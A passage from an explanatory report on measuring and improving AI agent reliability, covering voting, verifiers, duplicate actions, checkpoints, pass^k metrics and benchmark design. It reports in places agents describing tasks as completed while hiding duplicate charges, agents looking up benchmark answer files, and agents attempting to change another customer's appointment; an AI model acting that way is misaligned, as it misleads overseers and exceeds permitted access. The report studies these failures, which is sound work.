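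The full run came close to such a move. One position took 18 rounds of voting before the correct answer won, because in several replies the model misread which end of a list was the top of the stack. If the model had been right only 40 percent of the time at that position, voting with a required lead of three would have selected the correct move just 23 percent of the time, and a larger required lead would have lowered that percentage. Voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one at every step, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

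### Does ordinary work meet the same conditions?

MAKER succeeded because the puzzle meets four conditions that office and coding tasks meet only in part.

| Condition | Towers of Hanoi | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the full state | Three short lists | Seldom, because of unopened records, hidden workflows and other people's intentions | Often for the code, less often for live services and what users want |
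| The plan is known | A rule of two sentences | For routine forms, but not for a vague request | For mechanical edits, but not for finding the cause of a bug |
| Steps are small and answers are easy to compare | A move is three numbers | Two good emails may not share a sentence | Two correct patches may differ, though tests can compare what they do |
| Errors are mostly independent | Nearly | Copies of a model lack the same facts | Copies of a model can misread a requirement in the same way |

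The first condition matters most for a partly hidden environment. In the earlier laptop example, a workflow had raised the stored price above the limit. Ten copies of a model that saw only the original price would all approve the transfer, and their agreement would increase confidence without adding any information about the current price. A single agent that read the price back would do better than any number of voters that had seen only the original.

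Copies of a model can also share errors when nothing is hidden. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying their reliabilities as if they were independent. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of steps right, and half of its errors are random while the other half are mistakes that every copy makes. Voting removes nearly all the random errors, but the agent still completes a 100-step task only about 61 percent of the time. If all its errors were random, voting until one answer led by three votes would raise the completion rate to 99.99 percent.

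Starting each step with a clean context deals with a different kind of dependence. Rahman and colleagues found that agents are far more likely to make a mistake right after another one. MAKER avoids much of this because the positions of 20 disks are all the information the next call needs. A software project can't be described so briefly, and a summary may omit the fact that the next decision depends on.

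Cognizant describes MAKER as a way to carry out a known plan and names planning as the next problem. In a first attempt at planning, agents also propose ways to split a problem and vote on them. This version multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95 percent accuracy on six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a standard method and one right answer, so these results are only weak evidence about tasks where the hard part is deciding what to do.

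The office jobs best suited to this approach are probably long, repetitive ones with fixed answers, such as copying dates and amounts from thousands of invoices. Even in these jobs, the harness must wait for voting to finish before it acts. Three copies of a model can each propose a payment, but the harness must send only one.

### Checking finished runs

When answers can't be compared word for word, another model can judge them. Rahman and colleagues trained a small verifier, Scout, on step-by-step labels of agents' mistakes. The agent attempts a task several times, Scout scores each run, and the harness keeps the highest-scoring one.

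| Test | One attempt | Best run chosen by Scout | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

Rahman and colleagues applied the method and measured the results, so this is good evidence that checking can help. Scout chose better runs than much larger general-purpose models did, although it has only 4 billion parameters. It had no training on biological tasks, which may help explain the small gain on those tasks. But choosing among runs can't help when every run fails. It also requires several identical copies of the environment, so a company can use it when an agent repairs a program but not when the agent negotiates with a supplier.

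A checker also needs something to check against. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they correct themselves without outside evidence. A test result or a fresh reading of the database provides such evidence, but rereading the same record often doesn't.

### Judgments about what would have helped

The only evidence about remedies for the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied is Claude's reading of the logs. Claude judged that an independent checker and a written task contract could have caught the most errors. Re-reading the environment before acting on a belief could have caught 43 percent, a rule for stopping stalled runs 40 percent, and a record of where each stored fact came from 38 percent. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs (37 percent).

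These percentages are not success rates, because a checker might have missed the evidence or rejected correct work, and the agent might have ignored its warning. The estimate for restoring an earlier state is also probably too high for office work, because the agents in this sample hardly ever changed anything in a shared or outside system.

A task contract states the goal, the conditions that must stay true, the actions the agent may take and its budget. In the Alex Turner run, a contract that excluded changes to user accounts would have let the harness block the renaming. The closest measured test is the code check in Gao and colleagues' harness, which made a difference of only one task in 20. A contract can prevent forbidden actions, but the agent must still find a permitted way to finish the task.

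### Does looking again prevent a repeated action?

Re-reading the environment has been tested much more thoroughly. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied what agents do when they send a request, such as a charge to a customer's card, and get no clear answer. The service may have made the charge but its reply was lost, or it may never have received the request. Li ran 25,930 trials with nine models in simulated billing, email, support-ticket and similar services, and instructed the agents to do everything exactly once. The table gives the results for the six strongest models.

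| What happened to the request | Trials in which the action happened twice |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but reported an error | 8% |
| The request was delayed and went through later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When the reply was lost, these models usually checked the record, found the completed action and continued the task. Two weaker models repeated the action in 18 percent of such trials. Checking the record failed when the first request was still in transit, because the agent found nothing and sent a second request, and then both went through. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

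Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a payment request times out. It may be lost for good or waiting in a queue, and until it leaves the queue, every check gives the same result either way. An agent that always completes the payment must eventually resend a lost request, so it will also resend one that is delayed long enough. Waiting helps only if the agent knows how long a request can remain in transit. With simulated delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking produced exactly the right result in 84 percent of trials, and trials took 50 minutes on average.

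A better solution is an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. When every service accepted keys, the models attached them in 98 percent of trials, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. Most of the remaining duplicates came from first requests sent without a key. With the same long delays, a harness that added keys automatically got 94 percent of trials exactly right, in an average of a minute and a half.

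A check that shows out-of-date information can be worse than no check. The strongest models duplicated about 30 percent of the actions they could look up afterwards, but only 13 percent of those they could not. When they had no way to look, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had really happened. Agents rarely reported the duplicates, and in 90 percent of the trials that had one, the agent described the task as completed.

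### UndoBench

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured recovery separately from the ability to do the task. They ran each task twice with the same settings, once normally and once with a fault, and counted recovery only where the normal run had succeeded. In the main experiment, the service carried out the action but its reply never arrived. Two small Llama models completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs and recovered in 46.7 percent of the fault runs paired with those successes.

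These results look much worse than Li's for the same fault, mainly because the harness rather than the model decided to retry. In one of the three set-ups that Sah and colleagues compared, the harness automatically resent any failed request, and 53 percent of its trials produced a duplicate. With a stronger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same harness produced duplicates in 66 percent of trials. Li likewise found that automatic retries cut the share of trials with exactly the right result from 72 to 50 percent. A few lines of ordinary retry code can therefore cancel out a model's careful behavior.

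Keys raised recovery only from 43 to 53 percent in the main experiment. With just 12 tasks, that difference could be due to chance, and only three of them used services that recognised keys. Sah and colleagues then added support for keys to all 12 tasks and tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Recovery rose from 33 to 97 percent, with no duplicates.

They also moved the fault to different moments in four of the tasks, again with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

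| When the fault occurred | Recovery with automatic retry | Recovery with a check before each retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service changed anything | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

Sah and colleagues added the check after the main study, so these figures are exploratory. Half-finished changes were the hardest to repair. Every recovery in the middle row came from one cloud task, in which the check showed that the new service was already running and users only had to be switched over to it. In another task, the interruption left behind a lock file that blocked all further changes. The harness had no procedure for removing it, so the agent could see the problem but had no permitted way to fix it.

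### Why can't the agent just go back?

Many harnesses save *checkpoints*, copies of the agent's state that a user or the harness can restore after a crash. A checkpoint may contain the conversation, the agent's notes and sometimes its files, but not the state of outside systems such as a bank's ledger or a customer's inbox. If an agent pays a supplier and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the supplier still has the money, but the agent's restored state has no record of the payment.

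If the harness restores a checkpoint after the agent has made a payment, the agent will probably pay again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that rejected repeated transfers with the same reference number. The action happened twice in all ten trials in which the harness restored a checkpoint after a completed action, and in none of the ten trials without a restore.

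The bank's protection failed because the model wrote the request again from scratch. An ordinary program can resend a stored request unchanged, so the bank recognises the reference number. A language model may invent a new number or change the wording, so the bank treats the retry as a new transfer. Setting the model to always choose its most likely token doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

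The harness can avoid the problem by creating the key itself and storing it outside the checkpoint, so that every attempt at the same payment uses the same key. It can also log completed actions. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a recovery system called Crab that gives a restored agent saved replies to actions it already completed, so the agent doesn't repeat them. But none of the 12 agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

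Some external changes can be reversed if the harness prepares beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes that every tool save whatever an undo would need before making a change, and keep a script ready to reverse it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool would copy its contents. Payments and external emails cannot be reversed this way. A refund returns the money, but the customer has still been charged, so Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

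CoAgent therefore delays irreversible actions until the agents earlier in the order have finished and can no longer undo their work. The same approach would suit a single agent. It could draft a payment, have other copies of itself vote on the amount, and reread the invoice, all without consequences. The harness would send the payment only after those checks had passed.

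## How should an agent's reliability be measured?

Most benchmarks report an agent's average success rate, but two agents with the same average can suit different jobs. Suppose agent A always solves the same 60 percent of its tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B has a 60 percent chance of solving each task. The table shows the expected results if each agent attempts every task eight times.

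| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on a single run | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight runs | 60% | 99.9% |
| Tasks solved in all eight runs | 60% | 1.7% |

A company can find out which tasks agent A solves and give the rest to people. It can't do that with agent B, which may fail at any task, but B gains far more from repeated attempts, as long as there is a way to tell which attempt worked.

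### Three ways to count success

Each row of the table shows a standard measure. *pass@1* is the chance that one run succeeds, averaged over tasks. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where a programmer can generate many programs and keep one that passes the tests. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k in 2024 for work such as customer service, where each customer gets one run and expects it to go right. The names are easy to mix up, and Khanal and colleagues give GPT-4o's score on τ-bench as 25 percent pass@8, although the figure is pass^8.

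To estimate these measures, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The unbiased estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, for example, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21 percent.

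Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler, but it overestimates pass^k on average. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of success on a task and the tester runs it twice. The true pass^2, the chance that both runs succeed, is 25 percent. Squaring the observed rate gives 100 percent after two successes, 25 percent after one and zero after none, which averages 37.5 percent. The unbiased formula gives 100 percent after two successes and zero otherwise, which averages 25 percent.

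The tester also has to compute pass^8 for each task before averaging over tasks. Raising agent A's average success rate of 60 percent to the eighth power gives 1.7 percent, but its pass^8 is 60 percent.

### Results since 2024

In the original *τ-bench* experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of runs in the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25 percent. If it had been equally likely to succeed on each of the 115 tasks, its pass^8 would have been 1.9 percent. GPT-4o was therefore between agents A and B, since it nearly always solved some tasks and solved many others only occasionally.

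The 25 percent figure may overstate reliability, because a run passes if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information. An agent that violates the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's confirmation can still pass.

*E-Bench* (2026), a newer test of multi-step tool use in software products, reports both pass@3 and pass^3. With three runs per task, subtracting pass^3 from pass@3 gives the share of tasks that the agent completed in some runs but not all.

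| Model | All three runs succeeded | Mixed results | All three runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 58.8% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.6% | 25.4% | 17.0% |

Kimi-K3 failed in 26.2 percent of its runs. Slightly more than half of those failures were on tasks it solved in another run, so making it consistent on those tasks would prevent about as many failures as teaching it to solve the rest.

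*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure consistency. If you pick a successful run at random, this ratio is the chance that two further runs of the same task also succeed. For Kimi-K3 on *E-Bench*, it is about 80 percent. The ratio doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds, so an agent that always solves the same 5 percent of tasks and no others gets a perfect score.

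A leaderboard that gives only averages doesn't show how consistently an agent solves the same task. Qwen3.8 Max has the highest score, 51.3 percent, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which belongs to the same family of tests as *τ-bench*. Its pass^3 could be anywhere from about 14 percent, if it resembles agent B, to 51 percent, if it resembles agent A.

### How many runs does a claim need?

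Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The definition can change which runs count as failures. They would say an agent behaved reliably if it noticed that its reasoning was unsupported and handed the task to a person, but a benchmark that checks only the final database would usually record a failure.

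Once testers have settled what counts as a failure, they can work out how many runs they need. If an agent fails with probability q on each independent run, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives q ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. So 300 runs without a failure support the claim that the agent fails less than 1 percent of the time. Any failure during the test raises the number of runs required.

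| Failures during the test | Runs needed to support a limit of 1% | Runs needed to support a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

These are large numbers for a task that takes an agent several hours, and a 1 percent limit is not very strict. A company that runs the agent 1,000 times a day could still see ten failures a day.

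A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails once in 500 runs has a fifth of the failure rate that a 1 percent limit allows, yet it has only a 55 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to such an agent, as long as the testers set the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand.

The count of clean runs must restart whenever the agent changes. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence from one configuration may not hold after someone changes the prompt, the model, a tool or a workflow. If a developer fixes a bug after 250 clean runs and one failure, the repaired agent needs 300 new clean runs. Testing one version after another until one passes is also risky, because an agent that fails 1 percent of the time passes the 300-run test about once in 20 attempts. A developer who tests 20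 such versions should expect about one to pass by luck.

Fewer runs are enough if the aim is only to compare average scores. *VitaBench* (2025) ran its tasks 32 times, drew smaller sets of runs from those 32, and checked how far each set's average was from the full average. This is a practical way to choose the number of runs, but it makes larger sets look more accurate than they are, because they share most of their runs with the full average. For a set of 20, the measured squared error would be less than half the true value.

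Running the same tasks more times also can't make up for having few tasks. Agent A gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so repeat runs add nothing to the estimate of its average on new tasks.

### When runs share a cause of failure

The 3/n rule assumes that runs fail independently. Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of ten runs on each of 30 tasks. If the runs of each task are independent, they support a 1 percent limit on the average failure rate for those 30 tasks, but not for new tasks of the same kind. If the agent behaves like agent A, the ten runs of a task all succeed or all fail, so the test gives only 30 independent results and the limit is 3/30, or 10 percent.

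Most agents fall between these extremes. If every task has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task, a common approximation for the number of independent runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs, which supports a limit of roughly 5.5 percent. High correlations are realistic, since Fithian found that repeated runs of a task in METR's data usually gave the same result. To make a claim about new tasks, a tester should therefore prefer 300 different tasks to ten runs each of 30 tasks.

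Runs can also fail together for a reason unrelated to the task. If the company hosting the model had a fault on one day in a hundred that made every run fail, the agent's long-run failure rate would be at least 1 percent. A test of 300 runs in one afternoon would miss this fault 99 percent of the time, and so would a test of 3,000. The runs would have to be spread over many different days to catch it reliably.

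In a trial of Khanal and colleagues' benchmark, three models on free accounts reached their daily request limits after finishing the short tasks but before getting to the long ones. The missing runs were therefore mostly the harder ones, which raised the models' apparent success rates by up to 15 percent. The researchers replaced these models before the main study and recommend that testers report how many planned runs finished.

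### The Princeton study

An agent that succeeds in every run of a test may still fail when a customer rewords the request, or fail rarely but disastrously. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University proposed twelve measures to cover such failures. They borrowed their four main dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

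| Dimension | What the testers do | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times under the same conditions | The average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, combined with two scores for actions and costs |
| Robustness | Inject tool faults, change data formats, reword instructions | Accuracy after the change ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 and averaged over the three changes |
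| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

Consistency has three equally weighted parts. The first is the outcome score in the table, which is 1 if all runs of a task agree and 0 if they split evenly. The second compares the agent's actions between runs by the types of action it used and by how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one sequence into the other. The third falls as the agent's use of resources such as time and tool calls varies more from run to run.

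The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average so that good behaviour elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Even the separate safety score needs careful interpretation. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the full set of airline tasks, the top-ranked agent has a safety score of 0.97 but broke a rule in 6 percent of tasks.

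The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, GAIA, with 165 research questions, and the airline section of *τ-bench*, reduced from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Five ordinary runs of each of the 26 airline tasks give 130 runs per agent. Even if an agent succeeded in all 130, the results would support an upper limit of 2.3 percent on its failure rate, and only for those tasks.

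Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved greatly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but some still performed much worse when an instruction was reworded. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same types of action but in different orders. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

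Agents also became better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not consistently better at telling which tasks they had failed. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the most accurate agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, but its confidence barely distinguishes its successes from its failures. If you pick one of each at random, the chance that it was more confident about the success is only about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A person who checked only the tasks on which this agent reported low confidence would miss many of its mistakes.

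### Did reliability really improve less than accuracy?

The dashboard's newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't cover the current leading models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability score of 0.79 and 63 percent accuracy on GAIA, and a reliability score of 0.89 and 80 percent accuracy on the airline tasks.

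The comparison between reliability and accuracy depends partly on how each is scored. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds only 17 percent of the time but still scores 0.69 for reliability, so better agents can gain at most 0.31. The top-ranked agent scores 0.87, which is 58 percent of the way from 0.69 to a perfect score. Its accuracy is 75 percent, which is 70 percent of the way from 17 to 100. Reliability still lags on this comparison, but by much less than it appears to on a chart of the raw scores.

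The weak agent scores high mostly because of two features of the formulas. Robustness compares an agent's performance before and after a change, so an agent that does equally badly both times loses nothing. An agent could even solve a completely different set of tasks after the instructions were reworded and keep a perfect score, as long as it solved the same number. Outcome consistency is also as high for an agent that consistently fails a task as for one that consistently succeeds. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 13 percent accuracy scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as three agents with 69 to 79 percent.

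Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but some of the formulas tie the two together. An agent that is right 13 percent of the time can't score below about 0.55 for outcome consistency, because it fails most tasks every time, while an agent with 50 percent accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1. Similarly, an agent that always claims complete certainty gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it would appear to become more predictable just by solving more tasks.

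Outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result each time, counts for one ninth of the overall score, because it is a third of the consistency score, which is a third of the total. On the dashboard, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for outcome consistency and the second-ranked agent scores 0.87, but their overall scores are closer, at 0.84 and 0.86. Resistance to tool faults and changed formats counts for two ninths, although nearly all the recent models are close to the maximum on both. Rabanser and colleagues call the equal weights a default and advise users to look at the separate measures that matter for their own work.

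In the first version of the study, an error in the consistency formula gave a score of zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so four successes in five runs counted the same as a nearly even split. The corrected formula describes only the runs that took place and doesn't estimate the agent's underlying chance of success. With five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time has an average consistency score of 0.2 rather than zero, because its runs sometimes agree by chance.

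The agents could also find the GAIA answers in a file stored next to their tasks, or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answers will appear accurate and consistent. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked the common websites. They also found that agents had been failing every task with a spreadsheet because of missing software, which would have looked like consistent failure.

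These problems make the overall score a weak basis for ranking agents and also weaken the headline comparison. Results on single measures are more informative because they show particular faults, such as an agent's sensitivity to wording or its inability to recognise its own mistakes.

### Is consistent behaviour always desirable?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A tool for suggesting ideas should give different ones each time. An agent that always takes the same sequence of actions is easier to audit, but one that varies its actions may get around an obstacle. Their results also suggest that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

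Inconsistent errors are also easier to correct, which is why voting worked for MAKER. Eight attempts and a dependable checker could raise agent B's success rate from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent on tasks that can be safely repeated, but would not help agent A.

Agent A is the better choice for work that can't be repeated or undone, if someone knows which tasks it can do. Otherwise, its consistency is much less useful. For example, a refund agent that always misreads one rule the same way will overpay every customer the rule applies to, and repeating the test will only produce the same answer.

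How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be good enough as a coding assistant, whose suggestions a programmer reviews, but not for handling customers on its own.

### Does reliability fall on longer tasks?

The study by Khanal and colleagues, which found no benefit from giving agents a notebook, also varied task length in a controlled way, which the Princeton study didn't. They built 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of three types of work and four lengths, from under five minutes of human time to over two hours. The ten models attempted each task three times in each set-up, producing 23,392 completed runs.

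The study scores each task in three to six weighted parts, so an agent can earn partial credit. In one software task, finding the cause of a slow database query is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20, and passing the tests 0.20. The table shows the average scores without the notebook.

| Type of work | Under 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
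| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores for software tasks fell by half, while those for document tasks hardly changed. Khanal and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the agent can read and convert whole files at once. A software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25. So human time can be a poor measure of how long a task is for an agent.

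The averages also combine very different models. On software tasks longer than half an hour, the four strongest models fully completed 75 to 82 percent of runs, and the weakest completed 0.5 percent. So most of the decline in the first row comes from the weaker models. The long tasks were also different from the short ones, so some of the decline may reflect difficulty rather than length.

Short tests were a poor way to choose between some of these models. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both completed about 75 percent of the shortest tasks, but Llama completed 55 percent of the longest ones and Qwen only 34 percent.

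Partial credit shows progress that a pass-or-fail score hides, but it doesn't measure how useful the result is. In the database example, an agent that speeds up the query and passes the tests but corrupts the data would score 0.80, even though the data's owner would probably have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. They assume that a long task is equivalent to about four short ones, so the success rate on long tasks should be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B completed 22 percent of long tasks, below the 33 percent this predicts. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85 percent of long tasks, compared with a predicted 74 percent. The study therefore doesn't establish a general pattern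 of faster decline.

### Two measures that mislead

Khanal and colleagues propose a *variance amplification factor* to measure whether results become less predictable on longer tasks. The factor is the variance of success rates among the longer tasks divided by the variance among the shorter ones. The four strongest models had factors of about 2.4 to 2.6, while the others had 1.3 or less. The researchers conclude that a high factor is a sign of ability and recommend choosing models that have one.

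This variance describes differences between tasks, not between runs of the same task. Agent A would have a high variance because it always solves some tasks and never solves others, and agent B would have none. A model's average success also nearly determines the factor. If each task is either solved or not, and a share p is solved, the variance is p(1 − p). The table shows the factor this formula predicts for five of the models.

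| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor predicted from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The other five models show the same pattern, with somewhat larger gaps. The factor therefore adds little to the two success rates, and using it to choose a model could be harmful. If MiniMax M2.5 had also completed 94 percent of the longer tasks, its factor would have dropped to about 1, and a buyer who followed the advice would have passed over the better model.

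The study's other new measure is meant to detect the moment when an agent breaks down and starts looping or contradicting itself. It looks at the agent's last five tool calls and calculates their entropy, a measure of how varied they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the calls that used tool i. It records a breakdown when H rises above 1.711 bits. With five calls, H is 1.52 for the most even mix of three tools and 1.92 as soon as there are four, so the alarm sounds when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls.

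High entropy is often a sign of ordinary work. A programmer's agent might list a folder, read a file, change it, run the tests and read the file again, and the measure would classify this as a breakdown. An agent that repeated the same call forever, like the one that kept waiting for Alex Turner, would have zero entropy and never be flagged.

By this measure, two of the best models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, broke down in 19 and 13 percent of their runs on the longest tasks, while the six weakest models never did. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies. A simpler explanation is that strong models used a wider range of tools. The harness already had a better test for loops, which stopped any run that made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps.

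## Why can an agent pass its tests and still fail in use?

A reliability score covers only the situations testers tried, which are a tiny share of those the agent can meet. If an environment has twenty yes-or-no facts that the agent can't see, such as whether a shop has already partly refunded an order, it has 2²⁰ possible starting states, or about a million. If the agent has three reasonable options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences of choices from each starting state, and about 62 billion possible runs in total.

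Testers don't need to try every combination of facts, because most facts make no difference to most tasks, but nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. Random tests quickly find problems that depend on only a few facts. If each fact is true half the time, 300 random starting states will almost certainly include any given combination of five facts, but they have only a 25 percent chance of including a given combination of ten. Real facts are rarely so evenly split. If customers dispute one payment in 500 with their bank, a random sample of 300 orders has a 55 percent chance of containing no disputed payment.

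Repeating a test from one starting state doesn't uncover failures that occur only from other starting states. Suppose a refund agent fails whenever an order already has a partial refund, which is true of 8 percent of orders. A tester who runs it 300 times on an order without one may see 300 successes, yet the agent will fail on 8 percent of orders in use. The repeated runs measure only how much chance changes the result for that order.

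Most tests also begin with a clean environment and an empty memory. In CRM-Agent-Bench, for example, Banerjee and colleagues reset the customer records before every trial. This makes the trials comparable, but an agent in use starts each job with whatever its earlier jobs left behind. Pan and colleagues point out that an agent's later behaviour can depend on its stored task lists, permissions and login details, and on the lasting effects of its earlier actions.

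### Checking what really changed

A tester also sees only part of the environment. The agent's closing message may describe a refund that never happened. The transcript is better evidence, but it contains only what the tools returned. A field missing from a tool's reply may still have changed, as Gao and colleagues note, so a tester reading the transcript can miss the same side effects the agent missed.

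CRM-Agent-Bench deals with this by inspecting the records after the run. Its 555 tasks cover nine business areas, including retail, payments and travel. A language model plays the customer and sees only the agent's messages. Each task has a list of checks, which may cover the calls the agent had to make, their details and order, the content of its replies, the final records, and things it was forbidden to do. A run succeeds only if it passes every check.

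In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly processed a $15.50 payment, which earned the customer 155 loyalty points. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and other details that the tools had not supplied, and the agent wrongly said it had made up the earlier result. It then repeated the whole checkout. The checks on the calls, their order and the replies all passed, because the agent had made every required call and correctly reported 155 points. Only the check on the final records failed, because the customer now had 310 points.

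The sixteen systems in the main comparison succeeded on 64.3 to 83.6 percent of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate. Across these systems, 650 runs had acceptable replies but failed another check. In a separate analysis of 3,330 runs by six agents, 2,195 runs had acceptable replies. Of these, 252 (11 percent) failed overall, and in 206 of those failures the agent had left out a required call or made it too few times.

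Only one of the 3,330 runs failed solely because of the check on final records, so cases like the duplicated checkout are uncommon in this benchmark. That may be partly because only 200 of the 555 tasks check the records at all, and those tasks check only a few chosen values. Banerjee and colleagues added an unauthorised $1 transfer to a correct run, and it still passed because the check didn't cover the two balances that changed. Comparing the whole database before and after the run, and rejecting any change the task didn't allow, would catch such errors. Banerjee and colleagues credit two other benchmarks, AppWorld and STATE-Bench, with protecting unrelated records more broadly.

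Final records also don't show what the agent tried to do. One simulated customer asked to reschedule an appointment that belonged to somebody else, and thirteen of the sixteen systems tried to do it. The software refused every attempt, so the appointment never changed, and twelve of the thirteen still gave acceptable replies. A tester needs the log of the agent's calls to the software to catch these attempts, which matter because other software might not refuse them.

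Evaluators also need to score forbidden actions separately from completed work, because an agent that did nothing would obey every prohibition. On the 165 tasks that prohibited something, agents obeyed the prohibition in 91 percent of runs but met all the requirements in only 67 percent.

Banerjee and colleagues ran the whole benchmark three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 85.5 percent of tasks on average and on 78.2 percent in all three rounds. Every round used the same starting records, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would do with different ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved six agents' average scores by no more than two points. It changed 7 to 14 percent of individual results, but much of that was chance, since repeating the test with the same simulated customer changed 5 to 10 percent. Real customers may well differ from one another more than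 two language models do.

### Changing one part of the environment at a time

AgentRobustBench tests how well agents perform when the environment is messier than in a typical benchmark. Zhou and colleagues took 199 short tool-use tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, producing 3,522 new versions. They based the changes on faults that developers had reported in real agent software or that earlier studies had documented. They sorted the changes by the part of the formal model each one affects and tested 21 language models. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, on average and for OpenAI's o4-mini, which got 71 percent of the unaltered tasks right.

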